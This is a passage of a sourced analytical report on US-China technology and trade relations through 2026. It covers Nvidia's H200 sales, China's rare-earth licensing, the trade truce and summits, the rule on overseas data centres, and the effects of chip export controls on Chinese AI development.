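Nvidia's statements do not necessarily contradict the story. The company declined to comment on Trump's remarks of 30 October. Huang said that week that Nvidia had not applied for licences to sell Blackwell in China because the Chinese had made it clear they did not want the company there. But he could ask the president for a change of policy without applying to the Commerce Department. A spokesperson later told The Wire China that no product called the B30A was "planned, designed, or produced", but that does not rule out a request to sell some form of Blackwell. Huang said on 31 October that he hoped to sell Blackwell in China one day.

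Despite the advisers' victory, Trump agreed in December to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. A person familiar with the deliberations told Bloomberg that Trump saw less risk in the sale because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance (*Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains*, 2025).

### Keeping magnets from the American military

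After Busan, China had to ship more rare earths to the United States without supplying the makers of American weapons. *China to keep U.S. military from getting its rare-earth magnets* (Emont and Huang, 2025), published in the Journal on 10 November, reported how China planned to do this. Jon Emont and Raffaele Huang wrote the story, not Wei.

People familiar with the plan told the Journal that Beijing was designing a validated end-user system, which would speed up approval for buyers that Chinese officials had vetted and exclude companies with ties to the American military. The United States has run a scheme of the same name since 2007, under which approved Chinese companies can receive sensitive goods without a licence for each shipment. *China moves to shield rare earths from US military use*, a summary of the Journal's story, adds that approved buyers might have to accept checks of their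 facilities. A strict version could have cut off the many aerospace and car companies that serve both civilian and military customers. The details were not final, and China's commerce ministry did not respond to the Journal.

China already had some of what it needed to run such a system. The ban on exports to American military users was in force, and since late May China had required magnet makers to report their trade volumes and customers' names to a national tracking system.

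Bloomberg's *China and US Still to Agree on Rare Earth Deal* (2025) reported on 14 November that the two governments were still negotiating the terms of the general licences and had given themselves until the end of the month. China issued the first licences in December. Ford said that its magnet suppliers were among the recipients, according to Reuters' *Ford suppliers receive China’s new streamlined rare earth licences* (2025). The licences reportedly lasted a year and allowed larger shipments to a named customer. On 18 December the commerce ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, confirmed that China had begun issuing them, according to Porylo's *China Has Begun Granting Rare Earth General Licenses*.

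These licences did part of what Emont and Huang had described, because officials could approve a civilian customer such as Ford once and leave others waiting. But the licences went to Chinese exporters, whereas a validated end-user system would have approved the foreign buyer. The December announcements did not mention such a system. Beijing may have dropped the idea, postponed it or folded it into the general licences. The story described a plan that might change, so the omission does not show that the story was wrong.

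In June 2026 China put two American companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, on an export-control list. This confirmed that it was prepared to cut off particular American firms while supplying others. Military ties may not have been the only reason, since both companies are trying to produce rare earths or magnets outside China. The US ambassador, David Perdue, said Beijing had gone from controlling its exports to punishing those who looked for other suppliers (China Money Network, *China Tightens Control Over Rare Earth Industry, US Envoy Warns*, 2026). Perdue is a party to the dispute, but the choice of companies fits his explanation at least as well as the Journal's.

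### Who had the advantage

Before Busan, several commentators thought China had gone too far. Ma (2025), in *Here's how Trump can hit China's economy where it really hurts*, reported on 18 October that the Trump administration insisted it had the upper hand and that analysts thought the rare-earth controls could backfire. A week later, some on Wall Street were saying Beijing had overplayed its hand (Fortune, 2025). The October rule threatened manufacturers in Europe and Asia as well as American ones, which gave them all a reason to find other suppliers.

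The terms of the truce favoured China more than these critics expected. Most of the rules China suspended had not yet taken effect. The United States withdrew a tariff it had only threatened, but it also delayed a rule on subsidiaries that it had already issued. The Wire China (2025) concluded that the rare-earth restrictions had forced this delay, and The Japan Times (2025) called the strategy effective. China also kept the April licensing requirements, so it could slow deliveries again without announcing anything new. An analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described China's suspension as "a tactical manoeuvre" rather than a retreat.

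China did not get Blackwell chips, but there is little sign that it asked for them. In the Journal's story, Nvidia made the request, and Chinese regulators were discouraging purchases of the chip that Nvidia could already sell. The subsidiary rule is a better test of how much leverage rare earths gave China, and China got only a one-year delay of that rule.

How long the advantage lasts depends on how quickly other countries can mine and process rare earths and make magnets. Chen (2025), in *Analysing China's 2025 Rare-Earth Export Controls*, treats the controls as calculated pressure that also speeds up the search for alternatives. That search takes years. The South China Morning Post, citing its own sources, reported in May 2026 that Chinese officials were less afraid of tariffs and more confident than they had been the previous October. Wei had told Economy in January that both governments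 were using the truce to buy time. China was spending heavily on semiconductors, and the United States had stepped up its search for rare earths elsewhere.

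## December 2025 to December 2026: the chips Washington allowed and Beijing refused

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. By Nvidia's published figures, the H200 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, compared with 148 trillion for the H20, which China had turned down that summer. The American rule multiplies the number of trillions by the bit length, giving the H200 a score of 15,824, more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and the H20 a score of 2,368. The two chips are closer in memory. The H200 holds 141 gigabytes and reads 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 96 gigabytes and 4 terabytes per second for the H20. A Chinese developer would therefore gain more from the H200 in training models, which needs the most arithmetic, than in running finished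 ones.

Trump reportedly thought Huawei's progress had made the sale less risky. According to Bloomberg's unnamed source, officials had considered everything from exporting no AI chips to letting Nvidia flood the Chinese market and overwhelm Huawei. The source compared the two companies' AI systems, not their individual chips, and Huawei can put more chips into each system.

### Wei's "tactical pause"

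Wei attributed the decision mainly to Nvidia's lobbying, but she told Economy on 31 January 2026 that the company's attempt to sell the H200 in China had not been "smooth sailing". Members of Congress were resisting, and officials within the administration still disagreed.

In the same Hoover Institution interview, she called US-China relations a "tactical pause". She said both governments had accepted "strategic decoupling", meaning that each was building up its own capabilities to depend less on the other. Neither wanted a messy separation, and China considered a complete break impossible. A senior Chinese policy adviser had told her a few weeks earlier that China was trying to put its economy on a "war footing". Wei took this to mean that China was preparing for a possible conflict, especially over Taiwan, rather than seeking one. The phrase comes from one unnamed adviser, but it fits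 her December 2024 report that Xi was building a supply chain to withstand a longer struggle.

She also said China's leaders thought America was in chaos but still respected its power. The American capture of Venezuela's president that month had reminded them that Washington could make hard decisions.

Her analysis implies that the H200 was an awkward offer for Xi. A government that mainly wanted better trade relations would probably have taken the chips, but one using the truce to become self-sufficient would worry that its AI companies would keep relying on Nvidia. Other news organisations broke most of the H200 stories that followed, and those stories give some idea of which kind Nvidia was dealing with.

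### Why the H200s did not ship

In early January, Chinese officials asked some technology companies to halt their H200 orders, according to a report by The Information that Fortune (2026) summarised. The Information expected the officials to require companies to buy Chinese chips next.

The Trump administration set its own conditions that month. An independent laboratory had to check the chips' capabilities, and Nvidia could sell China no more than half as many as it sold to American customers, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy*, an analysis of the Chinese debate. Every H200 also had to pass through the United States for inspection before going to China.

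Beijing then seemed to relent. In late January it let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy the chips, according to Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026). ETO put the total for the three companies at 400,000, but said the Chinese permits were restrictive and the companies had not yet placed orders. Officials were also considering requiring buyers to take a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order.

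On 17 March, Huang told reporters that Nvidia had its American licence, that orders were progressing and that it had restarted production for China, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 19)* (2026). Chinese customers who had placed orders later told Nvidia they could not complete them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. By the time Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had not shipped them any H200s.

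On the flight home, Trump told reporters that Beijing was choosing to hold up the sales because it wanted Chinese companies to make such chips themselves. Greer said the next move was up to China. Both men had a reason to blame Beijing, but Nvidia's situation fit their account. A week later, the company still did not know whether it could sell the H200 in China and had earned nothing from it there, according to Caixin Global's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026).

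Lizzi Lee, a specialist on the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, attributed the delay to an unresolved argument inside the Chinese government. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, she wrote that China's leading AI companies wanted the American chips, especially for work that Chinese chips could not yet do, while security officials would accept them only as a stopgap while China built its own chip industry. She suggested that how many chips China let in, and for what uses, would show which side was winning.

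In July the two sides appeared to reach a compromise. *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia H200 Chips*, Liu's exclusive for The Information, cited two people with direct knowledge of a plan to relieve a shortage of AI chips. According to Trivium China's summary of the story, *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), China might import fewer than 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested early in the year. The companies could use the chips only to train models on public data, and would have to run the finished models on Chinese processors. China would thus get the H200 for training, where it most outperforms the H20, and Huawei would keep the rest of the market.

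American licensing records suggest that Beijing's reluctance was not the only limit on chip sales to China. On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Applications to supply Alibaba and its subsidiaries covered 948,950 chips, but the chips approved and not yet shipped included only 75,000 for Alibaba, according to figures in Caixin's Chinese-language article *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请* (2026).

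Washington had not approved most of the chips that companies wanted to sell, and Beijing blocked the ones that Washington had approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many H200s entered China after the July plan.

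Mast's release also supports Wei's remark about resistance in Congress. He objected that the approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, and accused Nvidia of proposing to sell through possible smuggling fronts.

### Summits that postponed the dispute

In January, Wei thought there was little room for a real deal at the summits planned for 2026. Trump was due in Beijing in April, but the Chinese were complaining that the Americans had not begun to prepare. She thought the summits would likely lead to Chinese purchases of Boeing aircraft, energy and farm goods, and she expected Xi to seek statements from Trump that would shake confidence in Taiwan.

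Trump's visit slipped to May. Wei was largely right about the outcome. The two governments set up a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade. The Board of Trade would reportedly discuss lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods on each side. Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026) found that Chinese leaders were pleased with Trump's "rhetorical concessions" on Taiwan and with American acceptance of the phrase "constructive strategic stability".

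The presidents did not settle what would happen when the trade truce ended. Asked about a formal extension, Greer said, "We'll see about that." Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, wrote for DigiChina that the meeting's main purpose was to renew the Busan promise not to escalate through chip and mineral controls, and that the promise did not appear to have been renewed.

The White House also asked for less on rare earths than before. In October 2025, it had said that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. In its May summary, it said only that China would address shortages of metals such as yttrium, scandium and neodymium. Benchmark Minerals' *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* interpreted the change as tacit acceptance that the April 2025 licensing system would stay.

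When Xi arrived in Washington in late September, the US government announced that the truce, due to expire on 10 November, would run until January, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump-Xi summit live* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China put its side into effect on 9 November by extending the suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027. The new suspension lasted two months, compared with a year for the first, so Beijing could threaten to end it much sooner.

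### Megaspeed and the rule on overseas data centres

While the truce held, both governments wrote new technology controls. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that Chinese companies would need permission to install restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use those models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempted technology that was already public and offered simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future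 of Chinese AI* (2026).

China was now trying to control something it made well, as it had with rare earths. But many Chinese AI companies release their models for anyone to download, and the draft largely exempted this practice. That limits how much China could use the controls against American companies.

In Washington, attention had turned to chips that reached Chinese companies through other countries. The New York Times revealed that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, had helped get them into China. The Commerce and Justice departments began looking at the company in 2024, as part of a wider inquiry into foreign buyers suspected of diverting chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

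Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after reports of an affair with a Megaspeed employee suspected of spying for China, and returned eleven days later. The scandal drew attention to how the Commerce Department had regulated chip sales abroad. Bessent, the treasury secretary, had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month.

On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule aimed partly at smuggling. Exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that someone would divert them to China.

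The other was remote access, which had been legal. A Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data and instructions over the internet, and download the trained model. The chips never entered China, so controls on shipping them there did not apply. Under the new rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence to provide large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies based in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November.

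John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the new rule for closing a loophole that China had used for years. The rule also left American policy in an odd position, because the Trump administration was now restricting Alibaba's use of chips in third countries after licensing the company to buy H200s and keep them in China, where American officials could not easily inspect them. Beijing could block the H200 sales but had no such power over a data centre in Malaysia, so Chinese companies may have lost more from the new rule than they had gained from the December decision.

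China's foreign ministry accused Washington on 17 November of stretching the idea of national security, and the government promised any necessary countermeasures. Trump arrived in Shenzhen the next day. Xi met him at the airport, a courtesy that Chinese leaders had rarely offered in nearly five decades, and the two talked for an afternoon on 19 November. Bessent and Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quoted the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who said officials in Beijing blamed the new controls on divisions in the administration. If so, they had good reason to stay friendly with Trump and hope that he would overrule his officials.

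China did not use its minerals to retaliate. The commerce ministry's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end on 27 November. On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on dual-use exports to the American military stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

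Washington was less restrained, and the next day the Chinese foreign ministry was answering questions about an American plan for new tariffs on China and other countries. An English-language headline linked from Caixin's *美国酝酿新一轮关税* (2026) put the additional tariff on China at 20 per cent. By early December, neither government had agreed to a lasting settlement, and both mineral suspensions were due to expire in January.

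### Have the controls held China back?

Chinese companies are short of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that the Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and even its best ones use more energy for the same work.

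The shortage may soon affect how often Chinese companies can release new models. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot has an interest in showing that it needs the chips, but the applications that Mast published, for millions of chips, also suggest that Chinese buyers did not think they could get enough at home.

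This is good evidence that the controls limit China's chip supply, though it does not show how much of the shortage they caused. Beijing caused some of it, at least between January and July 2026, by keeping out H200s that Washington had approved. The controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more than those on Nvidia's products. Huawei could fill the gap if Chinese factories could make enough advanced chips, but the United States and its allies have restricted the machines those factories need.

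The opposing argument is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they needed to improve. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to choose Huawei over Nvidia. ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Bernstein Research predicted Huawei would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia's share would fall from 39 to 8 per cent. A year later, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Every company that rewrites its software for Huawei's chips makes it easier for the next to follow, and harder for Nvidia to win back customers if Washington later relaxes its rules.

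DeepSeek's statement is the better evidence, because it concerns chips in use. But serving live traffic means answering users' questions with a finished model, which Chinese processors handle better than training. Beijing's July plan made the same distinction by reserving the H200 for training. Market shares are even weaker evidence of whether China has enough chips, since Huawei's share can rise just because Nvidia leaves. Xi had already pursued self-reliance for years when the controls made it more urgent and gave domestic suppliers a protected market, which the Chinese government then chose to keep.

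The evidence so far suggests that the controls have left China with fewer chips and slowed its training of AI models, and that China has made real progress in replacing Nvidia's chips for running them. Supporters of the controls can argue that even a year's delay matters when AI is advancing this fast. Critics can reply that the delay is temporary and the lost customers may never return. Who is right depends largely on how soon Chinese factories can mass-produce advanced chips.

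Wei's doubts are about the economy around those factories. She told Economy that Xi wanted AI, semiconductors and quantum computing to replace property as the engine of growth, but that these industries were far too small to make up for the property collapse. "You cannot expect everybody to be high tech," she said. A well-known Chinese economist had told her that a million families a year were losing their homes after defaulting on their loans. Local governments were borrowing to repay old debts, and many manufacturers were making the same products and earning little.

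Economy had seen the difficulty when visiting an electric-car factory run by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. The factory was due to make up to 300,000 cars a year with only a couple of hundred people on the factory floor. A plant like that can succeed technologically and still employ very few of the people who used to build or sell houses.

Xi can still direct funds to Huawei and its suppliers while households go without, so China need not run out of money for chips soon. Wei questions how long an economy can carry on this way, and a longer chip shortage would make the effort more expensive.
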